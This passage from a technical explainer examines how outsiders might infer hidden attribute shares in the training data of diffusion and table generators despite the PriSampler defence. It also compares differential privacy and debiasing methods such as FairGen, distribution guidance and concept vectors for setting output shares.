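A correction meant to prevent side effects can therefore reveal the real share. An estimate from eyeglasses alone would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with 500 images and about 1 point with 50,000, assuming the outsider knows the rates exactly. Combining several attributes would improve the estimate.

Tables are more exposed, because a push at t = 0 probably changes only one column. In the earlier example, 100 Adult rows contain 67 men, 40 of them husbands, and 33 women, 5 of them wives. Pushing half of the rows toward male and half toward female makes half the husbands female, but the table still contains 40 husbands. If the outsider knows from census data that about 60% of comparable men are husbands, they can estimate the original number of men as 40/0.6, or about 67.

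Pushing only the surplus can reveal the share even more directly. If the owner changes 17 men at random into women, about 74.6% of the husbands are still male. Assuming that all the husbands were originally men, the outsider can infer that 74.6% of the men kept their sex. The table now contains 50% men, so the original share was 50%/0.746 = 67%. This calculation needs no census data. Female husbands without any male wives also suggest that the owner changed only men.

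Changing only men who aren't husbands removes the contradictions, but the table still contains 40 husbands, which is evidence of the real share. These calculations use example rows, and a real attack would have to deal with errors in the generated data. But an outsider could do the calculations without access to the model, and could replace the single relationship column with a classifier that predicts sex from all the other columns.

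### Traces in the count and in image quality

Even the count may retain some information. With the deterministic sampler, where every model had the same push settings, the measured share of men rose slightly with the real share:

| Real share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, with push | 48.25% | 50.02% | 50.04% | 50.19% | 50.26% |
| VPSDE, with push | 49.28% | 50.22% | 50.50% | 51.06% | 51.68% |

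In both models, the five results increase with the real share. If the real share had no effect, this order would occur by chance only once in 120 times for each model. A fixed push toward "male" may fail slightly more often when men are rare.

An outsider who trained shadow models and applied the same push could try to estimate the real share from the count. Between real shares of 20% and 50%, the VPSDE result rises by about 0.05 points for each point of real share. With 50,000 images, a chance error of 0.2 points in the count would become an error of about 4 points in the estimated real share. For the DDPM, the entire rise over that range is 0.24 points, so the outsider would learn little. Hu and Pang trained only one model of each kind per share, and differences between training runs could hide the pattern. The owner can also remove the pattern by measuring s₊ and s₋ for each model and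 adjusting q.

Without shadow models, the direction in which an output share misses its target is a poor guide to the real share. In the test on gender and age, the output was more than 50% young and more than 50% male in all four runs, although the real shares were 79.4% young and 30% male.

Image quality could also hint at the real share. A model trained on photographs of 100 men and 900 women may generate men who are less varied or who more often resemble particular training photographs, and the pushes may distort images of men more. If an outsider measured FID or coverage for each group against public photographs, poorer results for men would suggest that men were the minority, but would not give the exact share. Hu and Pang do not report quality separately for men and women, so the size of this effect is unknown.

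The defence fails if the owner releases the model's weights, because anyone who has them can generate samples without the push and count how many have the attribute. The owner must therefore either publish only finished samples or run the model on a server where users cannot turn off the push. Samples released before the owner adopted the defence would also reveal the share.

### A test on language models

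The closest test of an informed outsider was done on language models. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, fine-tuned a model on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then used each of two preference training methods, DPO and GRPO, which reward some outputs over others, to bring the share of women in the model's output to 50%.

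One attacker counted women in the generated conversations. The other trained 35 shadow models on datasets with known shares, recorded how often certain words appeared in the models' output, and trained a meta-model to estimate the share from those frequencies. The table gives the average error of each attack in percentage points.

| Defence | Counting | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
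| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 13.9 | 13.4 |

Always guessing 50% gives an average error of 13.0 points. Both kinds of preference training thus made counting useless, but the attacker with shadow models still did much better than guessing. Only fine-tuning on balanced data stopped both attacks.

Individual words help explain the leak. Huang and colleagues found that, on prompts not used in the preference training, the frequency of "her" still correlated with the real share of women at more than 0.9 after either method. The correlations for "his" and "he" were weaker than before. In images, eyeglasses or hairstyles could reveal the real share in the same way.

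The result depended on the type of fine-tuning. The table covers models that learned to reproduce the whole conversation. When the models learned only the doctor's answers, counting did no better than guessing even without a defence, and preference training raised the error of the shadow-model attack from 10.0 points to 13.9 with DPO and 28.8 with GRPO.

Preference training also changes a model's weights, which a boundary push does not, so these error rates do not carry over to diffusion models. Still, the experiment contradicts the general argument that hiding the count is enough to stop an informed outsider. Huang and colleagues consider it generally infeasible for one defence to make every attack return the target share. They describe, but do not pursue, the stronger goal of making the defended model appear under each attack like a model trained on data with the target share.

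### Why differential privacy is a different kind of protection

Hu and Pang also compared their defence with differential privacy, the standard way to protect individual training records. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that replacing one person's photograph barely changes the probability of any result. To achieve this, the training procedure limits how much each photograph can change the network at each step and adds noise. (This ε has nothing to do with the image noise or the margin in the sampling bound.)

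They used a method by Dockhorn and colleagues for training differentially private diffusion models. All the training sets had 30% men.

| Training photographs | Defence | FID | Measured share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 446.35 | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | PriSampler on DDPM | 40.00 | 50.4% |
| 50,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 121.56 | 44.0% |
| 50,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 50 | 103.64 | 24.2% |
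| 50,000 | PriSampler on SMLD | 45.52 | 50.4% |

PriSampler's images were far better, but the two defences protect different things. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) notes that most differentially private methods aim to protect individual records while keeping aggregate statistics as accurate as possible. The share of men is such a statistic, so a differentially private model that still produced 30% men would be working as intended.

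The share receives little protection under this formula. Changing a set of 1,000 photographs from 30% to 50% men means replacing 200 of them. If replacing one photograph can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, replacing 200 can change it by a factor of up to e^(200ε), ignoring δ. At ε = 10 this is e^2000, which is no limit in practice. Reducing the factor for all 200 to e would require ε = 0.005 for each photograph. Luo and colleagues make the same point about protecting whole groups of records, and warn that the noise required can considerably degrade a diffusion model's output.

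The measured shares for the private models are hard to interpret. With 1,000 photographs, the images were practically meaningless, so a classifier's result of "100% male" is no evidence about gender. With 50,000 photographs and ε = 10, the faces were only vague shapes. Hu and Pang conclude that the smaller ε disguises the real share to some extent, but the measured share of 44.0% may instead reflect classifier errors on blurred faces. At ε = 50, the images were somewhat better and the measured share was within 6 percentage points of the real one.

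The training conditions may also have disadvantaged differential privacy. Private training limits how much each photograph can contribute, so with only 1,000 photographs, the noise easily obscures what they have in common. Hu and Pang also used batches of only 128, and larger batches usually help because they spread the same noise over more photographs. Better settings might narrow the gap in FID, but differential privacy would still not guarantee that the share stays hidden. For classifiers, Suri and colleagues found that noise-based defences appeared ineffective against this kind of inference, while resampling the training data could be highly effective.

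A formal guarantee that the share stays hidden would have to compare datasets with different shares instead of datasets that differ in one record. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) uses such a definition, called distribution privacy. The owner lists pairs of possible distributions that an outsider should not be able to tell apart, for example one with 30% men and one with 50%. The released result must then be almost equally likely under both distributions in each pair. Hu and Pang do not prove that PriSampler meets this standard, and the traces described above suggest that it may not.

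PriSampler is not designed to protect individuals, so a pushed image can still resemble a particular training photograph. An owner who wanted to protect individuals and also hide the real share could train the model with differential privacy and then push its samples, but Hu and Pang did not test this combination.

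## Choosing between this and other methods

The simplest alternative to pushing samples is for the owner to generate more than needed, label them, and discard surplus ones at random until the rest have the target share.

Suppose a fraction p of the model's samples have the attribute, and p is below the target γ. The owner keeps all of these samples and just enough of the others to bring the attribute's share down to γ. The final batch then contains p/γ of everything generated, and the owner discards the remaining 1 − p/γ. Raising the share from 30% to 50% means discarding 40% of the samples, and raising it from 10% to 50% means discarding 80%.

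With n independent yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations. If pᵢ is the share of the less common value of attribute i, the rarest combination has a share of p₁·p₂·…·pₙ, or ∏pᵢ. To make all combinations equally common, the owner cuts each one down to the size of the rarest, which leaves 2ⁿ∏pᵢ of the samples. The discarded fraction is therefore

1 − 2ⁿ∏pᵢ

For two attributes at 10% each, the method discards 96% of the generated samples. For three, it discards 99.2%, which means generating 125 samples for each one kept. *PriSampler* gives the formula for this share as a worst case and rejects the method as wasteful.

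Balancing each attribute separately discards fewer images than balancing every combination. If a model produces 30% men and 20.6% older people, independently of each other, equal combinations require discarding 75% of the images. To make half the people men and half the people older, the owner can keep every older person and an equal number of young people, which discards only 59%. The combinations are then uneven, with more than twice as many young men as older men. If the attributes are not independent, the owner should replace ∏pᵢ with the measured share of the rarest combination. For a single attribute with k values, the discarded fraction is 1 − k·p_min, where p_min is the smallest share.

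Discarding leaves each group as the model generates it, so it causes no distortion or contradictory table rows. For images, the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the labels. The classifier from the section on image generators recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. If a model produces 30% men, about 11% of the images this classifier labels "male" would show women, and a batch with equal numbers of both labels would contain only 44.8% men. The owner would have to fill 55.9% of the batch with images labelled "male" to get a true share of 50%.

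A fitted boundary can reduce the waste. At a share of 10%, the owner starts ten samples for every two kept. Stopping the other eight halfway through denoising, when the boundary already predicts "not male", cuts the computation from ten full runs to the equivalent of six. However, stopping early also discards some of the men the boundary misclassifies, which may make the remaining men less varied.

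### Changing the training

An owner who can still choose the training data can balance it, which usually brings the output close to balance, but not always. In *PriSampler*, one DDPM trained on 50% men produced 46.37% men with the deterministic sampler. With 50,000 images, chance explains almost none of that gap. Classifier error is unlikely to explain all of it either, because the same classifier labelled 49.37% of the images from a VPSDE model as men, and that model's training set was also half male. Parihar and colleagues cite work by Perera and Patel in which diffusion models trained on balanced data still generated more light-skinned than dark-skinned faces. Balancing also becomes harder with each added attribute, because the owner has to find enough examples of every rare combination.

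Fine-tuning an existing model on a small balanced set is even less reliable. Huang, Tsao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Diffusion Model*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 100 faces, half of them men, and the output was still 24 percentage points away from an even split. They then added a small network that learns during fine-tuning to tell faces from unrelated pictures. Men and women get the same label, which should encourage the model to rely on features they share. This reduced the gap to 5 or 9 points, depending on the extra network's weight. It also narrowed the gap in every test on unbalanced sets, though in some cases only from 28 or 29 points to 22. FID got worse in ten of twelve comparisons. The method works without gender labels, but it has no setting for the target share.

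FLIP, a generator for tables that Hyrup and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines fairness with differential privacy. It uses an autoencoder and a diffusion model adapted from TabSyn. During private training, each batch contains the protected groups in equal proportions, with a noise level calculated for each group. A second training phase makes the network's activations similar across groups. The aim is to make a protected attribute, such as sex, unrelated to every other column. This is a much stronger requirement than setting the attribute's share, and it would deliberately remove the link between "Husband" and "male".

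Conditional generation also requires training, but gives the owner direct control afterwards. The network receives the attribute as an extra input, and the owner generates a fraction γ of the samples with the input set to "male". The generated images do not always match the requested attribute. In *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on photographs of Black and white people. A classifier trained on real photographs disagreed with the requested race for 19.6% of the generated images of one group and 10.7% of the other, compared with 9.5% and 4.9% on real photographs. If all these disagreements were failures of the generator, requesting equal numbers would give a split of about 46% to 54%. The owner can correct this with the same formula for q as for pushes.

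Choi and colleagues' method, attribute switching, changes the input partway through denoising, such as from "man" to "woman". The early steps then give the face the broad features of one group, and the later steps add the details of the other. To test the method, they trained classifiers on the generated faces and ran them on real photographs. The smile classifier was still 88.1% accurate, but the gender classifier was only 55.7% accurate, close to chance. The method makes gender hard to recognise, so it suits an owner who wants to remove the attribute's influence, not one who wants a particular share of men.

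### FairGen and its memory

A text-to-image model is already conditional, because the prompt can name the attribute. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, use prompts to steer Stable Diffusion during generation:

1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt in two versions, such as "a male computer programmer" and "a female computer programmer".
2. A memory groups similar prompts and stores the proportions of men and women generated so far for each group. If women are below their target, the next image should show a woman.
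3. During the middle quarter of the denoising steps, the sampler replaces the usual noise prediction with a weighted mixture.

The mixture is

λ · ε_θ(x_t, prompt) + (1 − λ) · I · [ε_θ(x_t, male prompt) − ε_θ(x_t, female prompt)]

where λ is between 0 and 1, and I is +1 to steer toward "male" and −1 to steer toward "female". The difference in brackets plays the role of the normal vector n, but the network computes it afresh for each image and step.

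The memory matters most for small batches. If a program chose each gender by a fair coin toss and always generated the chosen gender, a batch of ten images would miss an even split by 12.3 percentage points on average. A memory almost eliminates these misses. If it records what the finished images actually show, it can also make up for failures: when an attempt to generate a woman fails, women remain below target, so the program tries again with the next image. Someone using a boundary push could likewise keep a running count of the output and push the next sample toward whichever side is short. This would make the calibration with s₊ and s₋ unnecessary, but it could not reach shares outside the range those rates allow.

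Kang and colleagues had a language model write 2,000 prompts about work, health care, finance and other subjects, which people then checked. They used half of these prompts in the tests, with ten images for each. For gender in Stable Diffusion 2, the method lowered their bias score from 0.734 to 0.231, compared with 0.508 for adding the gender to the prompt and 0.339 for fine-tuning the model. These scores can only be compared within the same test. They can't be read as errors in the share, because the formula printed in the paper cannot exceed 0.5 for a target of 50%, and some of the reported scores do. The score stayed between 0.201 and 0.272 for targets from 0% to 100% men, so the method handles uneven targets about as well as even ones. It was less effective for gender, race and age together, lowering the score only from 0.709 to 0.601.

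Steering in the first quarter of the steps had much less effect (0.496), while steering in the last quarter reduced the images' match with the prompt. Generating the test images took 14.9 hours instead of 12.3. Kang and colleagues list no training time for FairGen, but this leaves out fine-tuning the language model that writes the prompts. They counted genders with a vision-language model that agreed with human labels on 87 of 100 images, so the measured shares have considerable error.

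### Steering a whole batch

The batch guidance of Parihar and colleagues, which they call distribution guidance, needs no text. They convert about 2,000 labelled photographs into noise, record the h-space activations at each step, and train a linear classifier on them. During generation, the classifier gives each sample i in a batch of N a probability σ(u_i) of being male, where u_i = w·h_i + b and h_i is the sample's h-space activation. The average of these probabilities is the predicted share, p̂. A loss L measures how far p̂ is from the target, and the sampler moves each h_i in the direction that reduces the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for sample i is

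(dL/dp̂) · σ(u_i) · (1 − σ(u_i)) · w / N

This explains why the method mostly converts samples near the boundary. The product σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 for a sample with even odds and about 0.01 for one that the classifier considers 99% likely to be female, so the second sample moves a twenty-fifth as far. Classifier guidance toward "male" moves the samples furthest on the female side the most, because its factor, 1 − σ, is largest for them.

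The paper's discrepancy scores correspond to larger errors than those given in the section on setting the share. That section used the printed formula, which counts the error in both groups. But the unguided model scored 0.178 for a target of 50% men and 0.478 for a target of 80%, a difference equal to the 30 points between the targets, so the score is the error in one group's share. The output was therefore 17.8 percentage points from an even split without guidance, 11.3 with a preset gender for each sample, and 4.9 with batch guidance.

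Batch guidance had modest results for uneven targets. It missed a target of 80% men by 16.8 points and a target of 90% Black faces by 32.5 points. Both groups were minorities in the training data, which made these targets hard to reach. An owner who needs such a share should measure the result rather than assume that the guidance has reached it.

Parihar and colleagues also tested latent editing in h-space, the method in their comparison most similar to a boundary push. For gender, its error was only 0.1 points and its FID of 37.4 was the best in the test, but the example images had visible artefacts and looked alike. For eyeglasses, it worsened the imbalance, raising the error from 25.1 points without intervention to 33.0, while batch guidance reduced the error to 1.4. A fixed edit can therefore work for one attribute and fail for another in the same model, and images can be damaged even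 when the share and FID are good.

The method also works on Stable Diffusion, but a classifier trained on CelebA-HQ photographs was ineffective there, so Parihar and colleagues trained a new one on 10,000 images generated from prompts for men and women. With the new classifier, the error fell from 35.5 points to 1.5 for "a photo of a doctor" and from 23.5 to 9.3 for "a photo of a firefighter". A boundary fitted to one model's samples would probably transfer just as badly to another model.

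### Learning a direction without labels

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, find an h-space direction without an attribute classifier. To learn "female", they generate 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a woman" and add noise to them. The frozen model then has to predict that noise from the prompt "a photo of a person", with an adjustable vector c added to its h-space activations. They adjust c over 10,000 steps to minimise

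‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a person", c)‖²

The prompt no longer mentions that the person is a woman, so c has to supply that. About 200 images were enough. To set a share, the method picks the "male" or "female" vector at random for each image, with probabilities equal to the target shares, and adds it at every denoising step.

The vectors were tested on 36 occupations, with 150 images for each. They reduced the average occupation's distance from an even gender split from 34 points to 8.5, although they were derived from the word "person" and not from any occupation. When "successful" was added to the prompts, which tends to produce images of men, the gap with the vectors rose only to 11.5 points. The vectors hardly changed how well the images matched the prompts.

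The method failed badly for some occupations, which the average does not show. Doctors came out evenly split, but construction workers were still 90% one gender, hairdressers 86% and nurses 81%. If steering construction workers toward the majority gender always worked, a 90% share means that steering toward the minority worked only 20% of the time. Changing the proportions would then not produce an even split, even if the minority vector were applied to every image. For such prompts, the owner would need a stronger vector, with a higher risk of distortion, or a different method.

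### Methods from 2026

Newer work mainly makes the target easier to specify. In *Debias Anything*, the user names the attribute in sentences, and the method assigns its values across a batch in any proportion. The paper contrasts this with an earlier 2026 method by Vardhana and colleagues, which finds groups in the images by itself, so the user can set shares only for those groups.

Classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make a text-to-image model follow its prompt more closely, exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. *Debias Anything* notes that stronger guidance makes imbalances worse. Anyone who changes the guidance strength therefore has to measure the shares again.

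*EquiSteer* balances the output for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", but not for prompts that specify a gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor". This matters for any public image generator, because pushing half of all images across the boundary would turn many of the requested male doctors into women.

For models without text prompts, Luan and colleagues' method is the most flexible of the three. It accepts any target distribution at generation time and needs no new training, only a differentiable attribute classifier. It applies the classifier to the finished samples, which avoids the crude early estimates x̂_0 that many guidance methods rely on. Its drawback is that it must repeatedly optimise the whole sampling run, as described earlier.

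### Which method to use

The methods differ most in what the owner must have before starting. The table leaves out performance figures because they come from different models, datasets and classifiers.

| Method | Labels needed | Extra computation | Main threat to the share | Effect on quality | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary push | Samples for fitting the SVM | Very little | Failed pushes | Can distort samples | Sampler |
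| Discarding | All finished samples | Grows as the attribute gets rarer | Wrong labels | None | Finished samples |
| Balanced training data | All training samples | A full training run | Imbalance added by the model | Depends on the size of the balanced set | Training |
| Conditional generation | All training samples | A full training run | Ignored inputs | Depends on training | Training |
| FairGen | None for training; a classifier for past output | Moderate | Failed steering | Small loss of match with the prompt | Sampler and prompts |
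| Distribution guidance | About 2,000 images | Moderate | Uneven targets | Small in tests on faces | Sampler and h-space |
| Concept vectors | None | One optimisation per value | Strongly stereotyped prompts | Small | h-space and prompts |

For a small unconditional image model, discarding is the best starting point when the owner wants to control one attribute that isn't rare. If the model produces 28% men, the owner has to generate about 1.8 images for each one kept, which is a modest amount of extra sampling, and the kept images are undamaged. Discarding is also the best choice for secrecy, provided the owner generates the batch in advance, since delays on a live service could reveal how many images it discards. A boundary push makes more sense if the attribute is rare, there are several attributes, or sampling is very slow. The owner should then push only the surplus images and compare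 their quality with a small batch made by discarding. If the pushed images look worse, batch guidance is the next method to try, as long as the owner can generate at least 50 images at a time.

The owner of a text-to-image model should first try adding the attribute to neutral prompts, keeping a running count for each kind of prompt. This needs no access to the network, so it also works with a model that another company hosts. In Kang and colleagues' tests, however, it left more bias than FairGen and produced images that matched the original prompt less well. An owner who controls the sampler can therefore move on to FairGen, or to concept vectors if h-space is available. With any method, the owner should check the share separately for each common prompt, because an average can hide cases like the construction workers. A single boundary push is poorly suited to these models because one normal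 vector and one push strength would have to work for every prompt.

For a table generator, discarding surplus rows is the clear choice for most attributes, because rows take little compute to generate and their labels are already in the table. TabDDPM produced 67.43% men on Adult, so a balanced table of 50,000 rows requires generating about 77,000. Equal shares for the five race categories would require about 2.2 million, because the rarest category made up 0.45% of the output. That may still be feasible, but the 10,000 rows kept for that category would all derive from roughly 200 people in the training data, so generating more rows adds no new information about the group. For even rarer values, the owner can retrain the generator with the attribute as an input or choose a less extreme target. A push at t = 0 is suitable only if the attribute's relationship to the other columns doesn't matter.
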